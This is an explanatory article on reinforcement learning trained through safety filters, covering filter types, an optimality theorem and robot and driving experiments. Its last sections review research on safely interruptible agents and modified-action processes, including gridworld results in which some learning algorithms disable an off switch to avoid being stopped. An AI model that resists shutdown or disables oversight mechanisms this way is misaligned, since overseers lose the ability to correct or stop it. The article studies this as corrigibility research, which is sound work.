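# What a policy learns when it is trained through a safety filter

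## Safety filters and reinforcement learning: what the reader needs to know

A safety filter sits between a machine and the program that decides what the machine does. It checks each action the program proposes, lets the safe ones through, and replaces the rest before the machine acts. Engineers have built such filters for drones, racing cars, walking robots and simulated spacecraft, usually because the program is a neural network that learned by trial and error and nobody can fully guarantee its behaviour. They can add the filter after the learning has finished or run it from the start. If it runs from the start, the program learns from filtered behaviour and can turn out quite different from what the same learning method would have produced without a filter.

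### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) taught a simulated quadrotor drone to fly a figure-eight. The program reads the *state* fifty times a second, as twelve numbers that give the drone's position, its velocity, its orientation and how fast that orientation is changing. It then outputs an *action*, in this case four thrusts, one per rotor. After each step it receives a *reward*, a number that scores the step. Here the reward was exp(−2d²), where d is the distance in metres between the drone and where it should be at that moment. The reward is 1 when the drone is exactly on course, about 0.61 when it is half a metre off, and about 0.14 when it is a metre off.

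The rule that turns states into actions is the *policy*, written π. In current work it is nearly always a neural network, and it often gives a probability for each possible action instead of naming a single one, so that it tries different things. Training adjusts the network so that the policy collects more reward over a whole run. That total is the *return*:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and reduces the weight of later rewards. At γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for a little over a third as much as an immediate one. With no discounting, a perfect five-second lap by the drone would have a return of 250.

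To improve a policy, a learning algorithm has to work out which actions were worth taking, and the immediate reward is a poor guide to that. A drone diving at full speed through exactly the right point earns full marks for that instant and hits the floor a moment later. The remedy is a *value function*, which scores an action by everything that follows from it. In the standard definition, which the survey *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023) sets out, Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. It has a convenient recursive form:

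Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ Q(s′, a′) ]

Here s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the policy picks there. An algorithm can therefore estimate Q one step at a time by adding the reward just received to the discounted estimate for the next step, then moving the old estimate slightly towards that sum. Over many repetitions, the low value of a crash spreads backwards to the actions that led up to it.

Reinforcement learning algorithms differ in which data they can learn from. An *on-policy* algorithm, such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), which is popular in robotics, needs actions chosen by the current policy, so it requires new data after each round of updates. An *off-policy* algorithm, such as soft actor-critic (SAC), can also learn from stored data produced by an older version of the policy or by a different controller. This difference matters when a safety filter is used, because once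 the filter changes an action, the action that takes effect is no longer the one the policy chose. The designer then has to decide which of the two to record in the data.

### What a safety filter does

Mathematically, a safety filter is a map φ that takes the state s and the *proposed action* a and returns the *executed action* φ(s, a), which is the one that takes effect. The filter either lets the proposal through unchanged or replaces it with a different action, which is called an *override*. The proposal can come from any source. For example, the filter in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (2021) accepts steering and throttle commands from an arbitrary control algorithm and decides in real time whether to apply or modify them. Aerospace engineers tend to call much the same device "run time assurance", and computer scientists who work with finite models tend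 to call it a "shield".

A safety filter has to step in while the system can still avoid an accident. A filter that only checked for a collision in the next instant would be nearly useless. For example, a car doing 30 metres per second, 20 metres from a wall that spans the road, hasn't hit anything yet, but it can no longer avoid the crash because hard braking on dry tarmac needs more than 50 metres.

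*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this idea. It takes the largest set of states from which some policy can avoid failure forever, and counts an action as safe if it is certain to keep the system inside that set. A *perfect filter* ensures that the executed action is always safe and lets every safe proposal through unchanged. The second condition rules out filters that block safe actions unnecessarily, such as one that keeps a parked car's brakes on whatever the driver does.

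Safety filters differ in how they judge whether an action is safe. Some check whether the predicted next state lies in a safe set that engineers have worked out in advance. Others simulate the proposed action followed by an emergency manoeuvre, and approve the action only if the simulated system ends up in a state known to be safe. A third kind uses a learned classifier or value function, a neural network trained to estimate whether the situation is still recoverable.

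Learned filters exist because exact methods don't scale to high-dimensional systems. According to Oh and colleagues, computing the safe set by dynamic programming becomes impractical beyond about six continuous state dimensions, and the simulated car in their experiments had more than forty observation dimensions. They tried two filters on two driving tasks, with five training runs each. The filter that simulated ahead allowed no safety violations during training, while the one that relied on a learned value function allowed some, though fewer than either of two comparison methods that trained without a filter. The safety lemma for *FAITH* (2026), a method for learning filters for high-dimensional systems, likewise does not guarantee the deployed controller's safety, because the learned filter only approximates the ideal one.

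### Masking, replacement and projection

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) sorts the safety filters in the literature into three types by how they handle an unsafe action.

*Masking* removes unsafe actions before the policy chooses. Suppose a policy gives three actions probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first is unsafe. The mask deletes it and rescales the other two to 0.6 and 0.4. Strictly speaking, there is never an override, because the policy cannot propose an unsafe action. But masking requires working out the set of safe actions before every choice. This is easy with a dozen possible actions and much harder when the action is continuous, such as a steering angle. The continuous version that Krasowski and colleagues propose works only if the full range of actions and the safe range are both box-shaped and share a centre.

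*Replacement* lets the policy propose any action and substitutes a fallback if the proposal is unsafe. The fallback depends only on the state, not on the proposed action, much as a driving instructor with a second brake pedal brakes whether the learner approaches a junction slightly or wildly too fast. The fallback can be a fixed emergency controller or a random choice from the safe actions. When time is short, the emergency controller may be the only workable option, because it doesn't require a list of all the safe actions.

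*Projection* keeps as much of the proposal as it can. A delivery van with a speed limiter is the everyday case: the driver floors the accelerator and the van settles at the limiter's maximum, the closest permitted speed to the one the driver wanted. In general the filter solves a small optimisation problem at each step:

minimise distance(a, â), subject to â being safe in state s

and executes the solution â. The drone filter that Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues used is of this type. Projection needs a sensible notion of distance between actions, and sometimes there isn't one. Sounding the horn is no nearer to turning left than it is to turning right.

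Real systems combine these approaches. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), a paper about robots that play a touchdown game, the filter uses a fixed number of computation steps to search for a safe action close to the proposed one. If the search fails, a learned fallback policy takes over.

Krasowski and colleagues compared all three approaches on two standard control problems, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a simulated quadrotor. All three kept the system safe, and replacement, though the crudest, gave the best average performance across five learning algorithms. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) reports a compatible result for simulated spacecraft docking, where policies generally learned better with filters that switch to a backup controller than with filters that make the smallest possible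 change. The paper's explanation, which seems plausible, is that a backup controller intervenes only at the last moment, so the policy gathers more varied experience. These results come from a handful of small control tasks, and Hamilton and colleagues evaluated their policies with the filter switched off, which is only one of the ways an engineer might want to use them.

### Filter on or off, in training and in deployment

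Training and deployment are separate phases, and the filter can be on or off in each. That gives four combinations.

| | Filter off in deployment | Filter on in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| **Filter off in training** | Ordinary reinforcement learning. Safety rests on the policy alone. | A late addition. The policy's training contained no overrides; its deployment may contain many. |
| **Filter on in training** | The filter as scaffolding. The policy has to manage alone what it previously did with help. | The same pair throughout. Training and deployment match. |

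Researchers have good reasons to study all four combinations. Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 agents, some with a filter and some without, and evaluated them with the filter on and off. Engineers who intend to ship a filter are mostly interested in the bottom right-hand cell.

Accidents are one reason to use a filter during training. A policy learning by trial and error on a physical machine can break a rotor or injure a bystander. In the simulated drone experiments of Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues, ordinary training broke the safety limits on 82.8% of steps, compared with 0.22% with the filter on. This comparison slightly overstates the filter's effect, because the filtered runs also started only from safe states and carried a penalty for being corrected. The course also ran slightly outside the permitted region, so an unfiltered policy with no penalty for violations earned reward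 for breaking the limits. Even so, the best of the unfiltered runs that did penalise violations broke the limits on 67% of steps.

The other reason to train a policy with the filter running is that the policy gets practice working with it. A policy trained alone has adapted to a machine that does what the policy proposes, but a filter sometimes overrides those proposals. This mismatch typically causes *chattering*, in which the policy keeps pushing against a limit, the filter keeps pushing back, and the machine jerks back and forth. When Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues put a filter on a real drone whose policy had trained without one, the drone tracked its course poorly, while a policy that had trained with the filter flew more smoothly. Oh and colleagues accordingly recommend building the filter first, training the policy with it running, and deploying the same pair. *Turning Safety into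 Competence* argues that using the filter in both training and deployment is critical because the policy then learns strategies that avoid unnecessary overrides.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) shows this adaptation in a policy that learns to steer a drifting car by proposing how sharply its path should curve. In an early training episode, the filter changed the proposals heavily, but the car still strayed so far sideways that the episode ended prematurely. In a later episode, the filter made fewer corrections and the car drove for longer. By the last of the three episodes plotted, the proposals were smooth and needed little correction. Training also converged faster with the filter than without it.

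Running a filter takes extra computing time. The drone's filter solves an optimisation problem at every step, and each training step took about five times as long with the whole package switched on. Filtered training, combined with safe starting states, needed two and a half times fewer steps to pass a return of 200, so reaching that return takes about twice as much computing time overall. This is well worth it on a real drone, where flying time is scarce, but not in a simulator that takes little computing to run.

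The bottom left-hand cell, with the filter on in training and off afterwards, appeals to people who want safe training without the permanent overhead. Some methods phase the filter out during training for this reason. The danger is that the policy may come to depend on the filter, and the training score may not show this because the reward measures the policy and the filter together. For example, one car's policy might steer clear of a wall, while another's steers towards it on every lap and the filter turns the car away each time. If both cars complete the course in the same time without touching the wall, they earn the same reward.

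Any policy trained through a filter raises two questions, namely what the policy itself has learned and how much the filter appears to contribute. The drop in performance when the filter is switched off is an obvious measure of the filter's contribution, but its size depends on how the policy was trained. Without the filter, the second car would crash on the first lap, while the first car would drive just as before, even if its policy had learned to avoid the wall only because a filter was there during training.

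## The reward belongs to the policy and the filter together

The two cars earn the same reward because only executed actions affect what happens on the track. Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy according to the consequences of its actions, so training through a filter optimises the combined behaviour of policy and filter.

### The filtered decision process

Researchers usually write a reinforcement learning problem as a *Markov decision process*. It consists of the states, the actions, the discount factor γ, the reward r(s, a), and a rule P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s. Placing a filter φ between the policy and the machine creates a new process, which Oh and colleagues call the filtered decision process:

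P_φ(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, φ(s, a))

r_φ(s, a) = r(s, φ(s, a))

The policy can still propose any action a, but a affects the next state and the reward only through φ(s, a). If the policy commands a turn into a wall, the consequences are those of the command the filter substitutes. For the learning algorithm, the filter is effectively part of the physics. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues similarly describe the algorithm as operating in a safe environment protected by the filter, instead of in the true, unsafe one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) compares this view with one that treats the filter as the last stage of the policy. The machine receives safe actions under both views, but the choice between them affects how an algorithm can compute its updates.

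Every policy π has a corresponding *executed policy*, which gives the probabilities of the actions that actually take effect. Suppose that in some state π proposes left with probability 0.2, straight on with probability 0.3 and hard right with probability 0.5, and that the filter turns hard right into straight on. The executed policy then goes left with probability 0.2 and straight on with probability 0.8. In general, the executed policy gives action b the total probability of all the proposals that the filter turns into b:

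π_exec(b | s) = π({a : φ(s, a) = b} | s)

Running π through the filter produces each sequence of states and rewards with the same probability as running π_exec without a filter. So two policies with the same executed policy have the same expected return, however much their proposals differ, and more training data won't distinguish them. Which one training produces depends on other things, such as the network's starting weights, the noise the algorithm adds to explore, or a correction penalty.

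### A vehicle with a speed cap

Suppose a vehicle's policy proposes a speed between 0 and 10 at each step, and the reward equals the vehicle's actual speed. Any speed above 6 causes a crash. The designers want some margin, so they install a filter that caps the speed at 5. A proposal of 3 earns 3 and a proposal of 5 earns 5. A proposal of 9 also earns 5, because the filter lowers the speed to 5. Every proposal from 5 to 10 therefore earns the same reward in training.

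Without the filter, a policy that draws its proposals evenly from 5 to 10 crashes the vehicle four times in five, because four fifths of that range lies above 6. Some algorithms can realistically produce this even spread. Soft actor-critic, for example, adds a bonus for randomness to the reward, and among policies that all earn 5, the one that spreads its proposals evenly over the range gets the largest bonus.

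Exploration noise can make this worse. Suppose the policy aims for a certain speed, but each proposal is randomly up to two units above or below that target. If the policy aims for 5, half the proposals are below the cap and the average reward is 4.5. If it aims for 7, every proposal is between 5 and 9, so the vehicle earns the full 5 each time. Training therefore pushes the target well above the cap. With a target of 7, three quarters of the proposals would cause a crash without the filter.

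The result changes if the filter brakes to 0 when it overrides, instead of slowing the vehicle to 5. Proposals up to 5 still go through, but anything higher now earns nothing. This makes 5 the single best proposal, and a policy that has learned it drives at 5 with or without the filter. The filter permits the same speeds as before, but the policy now has a reason to avoid an override because it reduces the reward.

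This filter makes training harder, because a noisy policy has to stay well below the limit. With noise of up to two units, its best option is to aim for 3, which earns 3 on average, compared with 5 under the cap. Still, the example suggests another possible reason for the results of Hamilton and colleagues. They tested their spacecraft policies with the filter off, and generally got better results after training with a backup controller than with the smallest possible corrections.

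### When filtering costs nothing

Engineers have long worried that a filter limits how well a policy can perform. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (2020) identifies one cause. If the training method ignores the filter and an engineer adds it afterwards, the filtered policy is not, in general, guaranteed to be the best safe one. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, had already proposed running the filter during learning and having it interfere only when an action would endanger safety. The filter would handle safety, leaving performance to the learning algorithm. Oh and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, this separation does not reduce performance in the long run.

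Their theorem compares two ways of obtaining a safe policy. The first is to choose the policy with the highest expected return among all those with zero probability of ever failing. The second is to train an ordinary learning algorithm in the filtered process, with a perfect filter and no information about safety. Oh and colleagues show that the machine stays in the safe set throughout this training, however bad the proposals are. They also show that any algorithm that provably converges on ordinary decision processes with bounded rewards converges on the filtered one too. If the trained policy is within ε of the best possible return in the filtered process, then its expected return when run through the filter is within ε of that of the policy chosen the first way.

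The proof of this last claim is short. In the designer's problem, the best achievable value of a safe state satisfies

V(s) = max over safe actions a of { r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] }

where s′ is the state that follows action a. In the filtered process the equation is

V(s) = max over all actions a of { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E[V(s′)] }

where s′ is now the state that follows φ(s, a). A perfect filter outputs only safe actions, so the second maximum contains no option that the first lacks. A perfect filter also leaves every safe action alone, so the policy can obtain any safe action simply by proposing it, and the second maximum lacks nothing that the first contains. The two equations are therefore the same. Because γ is less than 1, the equation has only one bounded solution, so the best achievable values are the same in both problems. And since a policy earns the same return in the filtered process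 as its executed policy earns in the original one, a nearly optimal policy in the first gives a nearly optimal safe policy in the second.

A decision process with a safety filter is still an ordinary decision process, so existing convergence proofs apply to it if their conditions, such as sufficient exploration, still hold. These proofs don't show how fast the policy learns, and a neural network that would have converged to a mediocre policy without a filter may do the same with one.

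Oh and colleagues prove that a sufficiently permissive filter doesn't reduce long-run performance under strict safety, where the permitted probability of an accident is zero. Their proof uses the largest possible safe set and allows continuous states and actions. In the version published in July 2026, they describe it as the first proof that such a filter doesn't reduce performance. That claim needs some qualification, because *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, published in March 2025, contains an optimality theorem for filters that keep the probability of an accident below a chosen limit.

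The theorem does not cover the policy without its filter. A perfect filter for the vehicle must permit every speed up to 6, but it can replace a higher proposal with any safe speed. One such filter could reduce it to 6, and another could brake to 0. The theorem guarantees a best reward of 6 per step with either. With the first filter, a policy that always proposes 10 is optimal, but it crashes immediately when the filter is off. With the second, the only optimal proposal is 6, which is safe without the filter but leaves no margin. The unfiltered policy also got worse when the capping filter was made perfect by raising its cap from 5 to 6. Without the filter, a policy that spread its proposals evenly between 5 and 10 survived one time in five, whereas one that spreads them evenly between 6 and 10 practically always crashes.

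### What happens when the premises fail

The theorem's most demanding premise is that the filter is perfect. If the filter misses some unsafe actions, the safety guarantee no longer holds, and training may reward the policy for finding those actions. If the filter is too strict, the policy stays safe but can't reach the best safe return, as when the original speed cap of 5 reduced the vehicle's reward by one unit per step. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) also warns that an inaccurate shield can discard the best safe actions.

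*FAITH* shows both kinds of error in an experiment on a problem simple enough to have a known optimum. A point moves along a line and has to stay within one unit of the centre. The policy controls the point's acceleration, within a fixed limit, and the reward rises as the point approaches targets two units from the centre, outside the permitted range. The best safe strategy is therefore to move towards the boundary and brake just in time. The researchers trained policies through an exact filter, a learned filter, and a simplified filter that ignores the acceleration limit. They ran the simplified filter at a cautious and a loose setting.

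| Filter | Return (higher is better) | Runs that stayed safe |
|---|---|---|
| None needed: the known optimal controller | −219.4 | 100% |
| Exact | −219.4 | 100% |
| Learned | −220.6 | 100% |
| Simplified, cautious setting | −241.4 | 99.95% |
| Simplified, loose setting | −187.5 | 0% |

With the exact filter, ordinary reinforcement learning came within 0.03 of the optimum, as the theorem predicts. The cautious filter lowered the return by about 22 units. The loose filter gave a higher return than any safe controller could achieve, because the policy left the permitted range in every run. A high return with an imperfect filter can be a sign that the filter isn't working.

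Small errors in a shield's safety estimates need not reduce the return much. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bounds the loss for shields that judge safety with an approximate value function. If each reward lies between −Z and Z and the approximation error is ε, then, under some conditions on the shield's model, the shield lowers the return by at most 2Zε/(1 − γ). The best and worst conceivable returns differ by 2Z/(1 − γ), so an error of 0.01 lowers the return by at most 1% of that range. That is still a large loss if the returns of all the useful policies fall within a small part of the range.

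The filter must also stay the same over time. If its cap rises from 5 to 6 halfway through training, a proposal of 6 becomes more valuable, and estimates from the first half are out of date. Standard convergence proofs assume a fixed filter. Moving obstacles also cause trouble because they change the set of safe actions. Krasowski and colleagues say they know of no straightforward way to preserve their convergence result for projection when the safe set depends on time. Including the obstacle's position in the state often fixes this, because the filter's rule then stays the same even though its decisions vary.

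A changing filter can work well. The standard version of *FAITH* trains the filter alongside the policy and holds it fixed only during each policy update. This gave a return of −220.6 on the line problem and 19.2 on a simulated car task. Training a new policy through the finished filter, now held fixed, gave −221.1 and 18.5. Training the two together gave a slightly higher return on both tasks, so these results show no sign that the changing filter did harm.

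Training also has to begin in a state from which the machine can avoid failure. Oh and colleagues prove that outside the safe set, every fixed policy has some chance of eventual failure. If a car is already too close to a wall to stop, no filter can find a safe action, so a projection filter has nothing to project onto. *FAITH* handles such starts by choosing the action with the lowest predicted peak harm. In the line experiment, failure was already unavoidable from 350 of the sampled starting states. From those, the learned filter braked at once and matched the optimal controller's average overshoot of 0.15 units. Limiting the harm is sensible engineering, but the theorem offers no guarantee for these states.

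Finally, the same filter has to run in deployment, because the theorem doesn't apply without it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) trained policies with a shield and switched it off after 1,000 episodes. The policies still earned good returns, because the shield had led them to rewards they might otherwise have missed, but safety violations reappeared. Phasing the shield out instead led to far fewer violations than training without one, but didn't eliminate them.

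The reverse mistake, training a policy without the filter and adding it later, can also reduce the return. *FAITH* tested this with its learned filter, and the return fell from −220.6 to −230.5 on the line problem and from 19.2 to 9.0 on the car task. Part of the drop may come from a worse filter, since the filter learned from data that the unadapted policy helped generate, and the share of safe runs also fell slightly. But a small change in the filter's quality can't easily explain the loss of about half the return on the car task.

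### The driving experiments

Oh and colleagues tested their approach on Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated robot tasks, using a small car with two independently driven wheels. In the Goal task, the car must reach a fixed point without touching four pillars or the surrounding square wall. In the Circle task, the car earns reward for driving fast along the edge of a circle inside the wall and fails if it crosses the wall. They ran each method five times with different random seeds.

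Both filters used a fallback policy that had learned to avoid failure. The value-based filter relied on a neural network's estimate of whether the situation was safe. The rollout-based filter simulated the proposed action, followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and approved the action only if the car safely slowed almost to a stop. A stationary car stays safe in these tasks, so this check is reliable. The filter still isn't perfect in the theorem's sense, because it may reject a safe action if the fallback policy can't stop the car in time.

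For comparison, the researchers trained soft actor-critic without a filter, ending each episode at the first violation. They also ran constrained policy optimization, an algorithm that tries to keep expected violations below a set limit. Only the rollout-based filter prevented every violation. Constrained policy optimization had the most violations in Goal, and unfiltered soft actor-critic had the most in Circle.

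In Goal, the filtered policies reached about the same return as unfiltered soft actor-critic. Constrained policy optimization was well behind after the shared budget of 100,000 steps, but eventually caught up. In Circle, the policy that trained with the rollout-based filter learned fastest and finished with a clearly higher return than all the others, including constrained policy optimization after a much longer run.

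The theorem doesn't predict that advantage. A filter can't raise the best return available to safe policies, so the other methods must have reached worse solutions than they could have found. Oh and colleagues suggest a plausible reason for the faster learning. In Circle, an inexperienced policy often hits the wall when it pursues speed, and the filter keeps the car on the track, where it collects useful experience. In Goal, the direct route is often clear, so the filter has less to prevent.

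These results support filtered training as a practical method, but they test the theorem less well than the line experiment does, because nobody knows the best safe return on either task. The count of zero violations also covers only the task training. It leaves out the earlier training of the safety policy behind the filters, which took two million steps, at least thirteen times as many as either driving task. An engineer can reuse the filter for other tasks with the same car and obstacles, without repeating that training for each one. On a physical robot, however, the crashes needed to learn a filter could defeat much of the purpose of using one.

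A larger test in *FAITH* used a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, which had to walk without entering protected areas. The filtered policy stayed safe in 99.95% of runs and earned 97% of the return of an ordinary walking policy. The ordinary policy entered the protected areas in about a fifth of runs, so part of the 3% gap may come from routes that no safe policy could take.

### Playing against an opponent

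The theorem assumes that the environment follows fixed rules, but an opponent changes its behaviour and may look for weaknesses. In September 2026, *Turning Safety into Competence* extended the result to two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. In these games, a perfect filter has to keep its own player safe whatever the opponent does. The main concept is a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of policies where neither player can do better by changing only its own policy.

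The paper proves that if two policies are in equilibrium in the filtered game, their executed versions are in equilibrium in the original game among players who use only safe policies. If one player could gain by switching to another safe policy, that player could have made the same gain in the filtered game by proposing the same actions, because a perfect filter would have let them through. The policies would then not have been in equilibrium in the filtered game. The argument doesn't cover an opponent who is willing to take unsafe actions.

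The researchers tested the method on four-legged robots that race to opposite ends of a 5.2 by 3 metre field. A robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. They first trained a filter against an adversary that tried to make the robot fail, then trained the playing policies through this filter, without an explicit model of the filter or a penalty for overrides. For comparison, they trained four sets of policies by other methods without a filter, and tested each alone and with the same filter added in deployment. They also ran an attack-and-defence version of the game, in which one robot must reach a line before time runs out.

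| Training method | Race: no filter | Race: filter in deployment | Attack and defence: no filter | Attack and defence: filter in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End the episode at a violation | 56.0% | 51.3% | 68.1% | 46.0% |
| Fixed penalty for violations | 52.8% | 53.5% | 51.4% | 41.6% |
| Constrained policy optimization | 37.6% | 40.5% | 22.3% | 30.6% |
| Adjustable penalty | 37.2% | 44.6% | 63.0% | 49.5% |
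| Train through the filter | – | 76.5% | – | 77.5% |

The percentages are average win rates against the other methods, over five training runs. In the race, adding the filter late raised the share of games without a violation by as much as 22 percentage points but had little effect on winning. In attack and defence, it reduced the win rate for three of the four methods. The win rate of the policies trained with episodes that ended at a violation fell by 22 points, and these policies didn't become any safer. Win rates for some methods varied a lot between training runs, so the exact differences are uncertain, but the policies that trained through the filter won most often in both games.

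The paper's explanation is that these policies learned to cooperate with the filter. The other policies repeatedly proposed unsafe actions in some situations, and the resulting overrides disrupted their play. In this game, an interruption can make a robot lose the race, much as braking to 0 made the vehicle lose its reward, so avoiding overrides can increase the policy's reward even without a penalty for them. To cooperate in this sense, a policy only has to propose actions that work well once the filter has acted on them, even if it would be unsafe without the filter.

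The policies that trained through the filter were also harder to beat. In the race, their strongest opponent won 11 percentage points more games than it lost against them. For the other methods, that margin ranged from 54 to 75 points. Some of the opponents had no filter, so this is evidence that the policies can withstand reckless play, which the theorem doesn't cover. But the researchers tested them only against the nine methods in the tournament, and an opponent trained specifically to beat them might do better. Even with the filter, the robots still broke a safety rule in 10% of races.

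The researchers then tested a real robot against a human in attack and defence, with ten trials in each role. The robot trained through the filter scored in seven attacks and held out in seven defences, while the best alternative scored in five and held out in six. Those margins are small for ten trials. The alternatives also all played without a filter, so the hardware results don't separate the benefit of training through the filter from the benefit of playing with one.

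## Whether the learner is told that it was overridden

A learning algorithm works from a record in which each entry usually holds a state, an action, the reward that followed and the next state. After an override, there are two actions but only one outcome. Suppose the policy of the speed-capped vehicle proposes 9, the filter lowers it to 5, and the vehicle earns a reward of 5. Either action can be accurately recorded with that reward. An entry with the proposed action describes the filtered system, where proposing 9 earns 5, while an entry with the executed action describes the vehicle alone.

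The same algorithm can learn different policies depending on whether its training data records the override. How much this matters depends on how the algorithm estimates what will happen next.

### Interruptions that should leave no trace

Research on this question began with a person pressing a button rather than an automatic filter. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that can either sort boxes indoors or go outside and carry boxes in. Carrying is more important, so it earns 1 and sorting earns 0.6. But it rains half the time, and when it rains someone has to shut the robot down and bring it inside, which earns nothing. These shutdowns change the task, even though the designers chose the right reward. An attempt to carry a box now earns 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors.

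Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting the interrupted episodes to fix this is likely to introduce a bias of its own. If people step in only when something is going wrong, for example, the remaining episodes make a risky choice look better than it is.

They suggest treating an interruption as a temporary change of policy. While the interruption lasts, the robot follows an *interruption policy*, such as stopping or backing away from a cliff, and the record shows those actions as if the robot had chosen them. In a given state s, the robot then takes action a with probability

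θI(s) · π_INT(a | s) + (1 − θI(s)) · π(a | s)

where π is the robot's own policy, π_INT is the interruption policy, I(s) is the probability that the state triggers an interruption, and θ is the probability that a triggered interruption takes effect. Roughly, a policy is *safely interruptible* if it ends up behaving as well as the best uninterrupted policy would from the same point, as though nobody would ever interrupt it again.

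Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning, one of the oldest reinforcement learning algorithms, has this property, and that a close relative called Sarsa does not. Both keep a table of values and update it after each step:

Q(s, b) ← (1 − α) Q(s, b) + α [ r + γ · (estimated value of s′) ]

Here b is the action in the record, α is the learning rate and s′ is the next state. Q-learning values s′ at max Q(s′, a′), the value of the best action available there, while Sarsa uses Q(s′, b′), where b′ is the action the robot actually took next. If the operator forces a bad action in s′, that action lowers Sarsa's estimate for the previous step but does not affect Q-learning's, as long as a better action is available in s′.

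The proof uses a small example with a discount factor of 0.5. A robot can stay where it is and earn 0.9 per step, or keep passing through a second state and earn 1 per step. Without interruptions, staying is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8 and moving is worth 2. If an operator interrupts the robot in the second state at least half the time, and an interrupted step earns nothing, moving is worth less than 1.75. Sarsa therefore learns to avoid the second state, while Q-learning still learns to move.

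A small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too. When it looks up the value of the next state, it can draw an action from the robot's own policy instead of using the one the operator forced. *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016), a notice from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), presented the work as a new approach to *corrigibility*, the problem of building AI systems that don't resist correction. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether algorithms that search for a good policy directly, without a table of values, could also be made safely interruptible.

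### A decision process with modified actions

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, widened the question from interruptions to any change between the action a policy selects and the one that takes effect. Their *modified-action Markov decision process* is an ordinary decision process with one extra ingredient:

P_A(b | π, s)

This is the probability that action b takes effect in state s when the policy is π. They call π the *virtual policy* and the resulting behaviour the *empirical policy*. For a safety filter, the empirical policy is the executed policy from the previous section. Masking fits as well, because P_A can delete the unsafe actions and rescale the probabilities of the rest.

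The filtered decision process treats the override as part of the environment, so the action is whatever the policy proposed. Langlois and Everitt leave the environment unchanged and put the override between the policy and the action, so their learning algorithms receive the executed action. Their framework is broader because P_A depends on the whole policy, not just one proposal. It can describe a supervisor who inspects the neural network before letting it act, or a robot with a damaged motor.

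In an ordinary decision process, the standard learning objectives all lead to an optimal policy. Langlois and Everitt show that they lead to different policies once something modifies the learner's actions.

Evolution strategies search directly for the policy with the highest expected return. They run many slightly different policies and move towards those that score well. The overrides are in place during these runs, so the search favours policies that work well under them. The best policy may avoid states where overrides are common, or it may propose actions that don't trigger them. An evolution strategy doesn't record individual actions, so there is no need to choose which action to store. However, it ignores most of the information in each run, which usually makes the search much harder.

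Q-learning aims at a table that satisfies

Q(s, b) = r(s, b) + γ E[ max Q(s′, a′) ]

where the maximum is over all actions a′. P_A doesn't appear anywhere in this equation. The reward and the next state depend on b, the action that really took effect, and the maximum assumes that the policy will be free to take any action it likes afterwards. This is exactly the equation for the original environment without overrides, so it has the same solution. Q-learning credited to executed actions therefore converges to the policy that would be best with no filter, provided that every action keeps taking effect in every state, however rarely.

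For Sarsa, the result depends on which next action goes into the update. In *virtual Sarsa*, a′ is a fresh draw from the policy itself:

Q(s, b) = r(s, b) + γ E[ Q(s′, a′) ], with a′ drawn from π

P_A does not appear here either. These are the values the policy would have if nothing modified its actions, and a policy is optimal if it always picks the action with the highest of its own true values. Virtual Sarsa, another name for Orseau and Armstrong's repaired version of Sarsa, therefore reaches the same policy as Q-learning, under similar conditions on exploration.

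*Empirical Sarsa* uses the next action that actually took effect:

Q(s, b) = r(s, b) + γ E[ Q(s′, b′) ], with b′ drawn from P_A

The equation now includes the overrides, but only from the next step on. Q(s, b) is the expected return if action b takes effect in state s and the policy runs under overrides from then on. The policy then proposes the action with the highest Q, as if its proposal were certain to go through. For example, a driving policy may learn to avoid a road where a supervisor keeps taking the wheel, but once it is on that road, it will keep proposing the turn that the supervisor blocks.

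Empirical Sarsa may never converge. In a counterexample by Langlois and Everitt, one action looks best as long as the policy sometimes does something else. If the policy always chooses that action, a supervisor replaces it with a bad one, and another action looks better. Once the policy moves away, the original action looks best again, so no policy satisfies the equations. Langlois and Everitt prove that empirical Sarsa converges to a solution when one exists, given enough exploration.

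### The off switch and the whisky

Langlois and Everitt tested these predictions in slightly modified versions of two small grid worlds from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike et al., 2017). In Off-Switch, the agent has to reach a goal, but a supervisor may stop it permanently on the way. The agent can prevent this by pressing a button that disables the off switch, but the designers don't want it to press the button.

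In Whisky-Gold, a bottle of whisky lies on the direct route to the goal. Drinking it earns a small reward, but afterwards a random move replaces the agent's chosen move 90% of the time. Langlois and Everitt shrank the grid to four squares by two. On a grid that small, random moves would have reduced the agent's reward too little, so they biased the moves away from the goal. Here the designers want the agent to go around the bottle.

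| Algorithm | How it values the next state | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution strategy | It doesn't; it scores whole runs | Yes | No |
| Empirical Sarsa | By the action executed next | Yes | No |
| Virtual Sarsa | By an action drawn from the policy | No | Yes |
| Q-learning | By the best action available | No | Yes |

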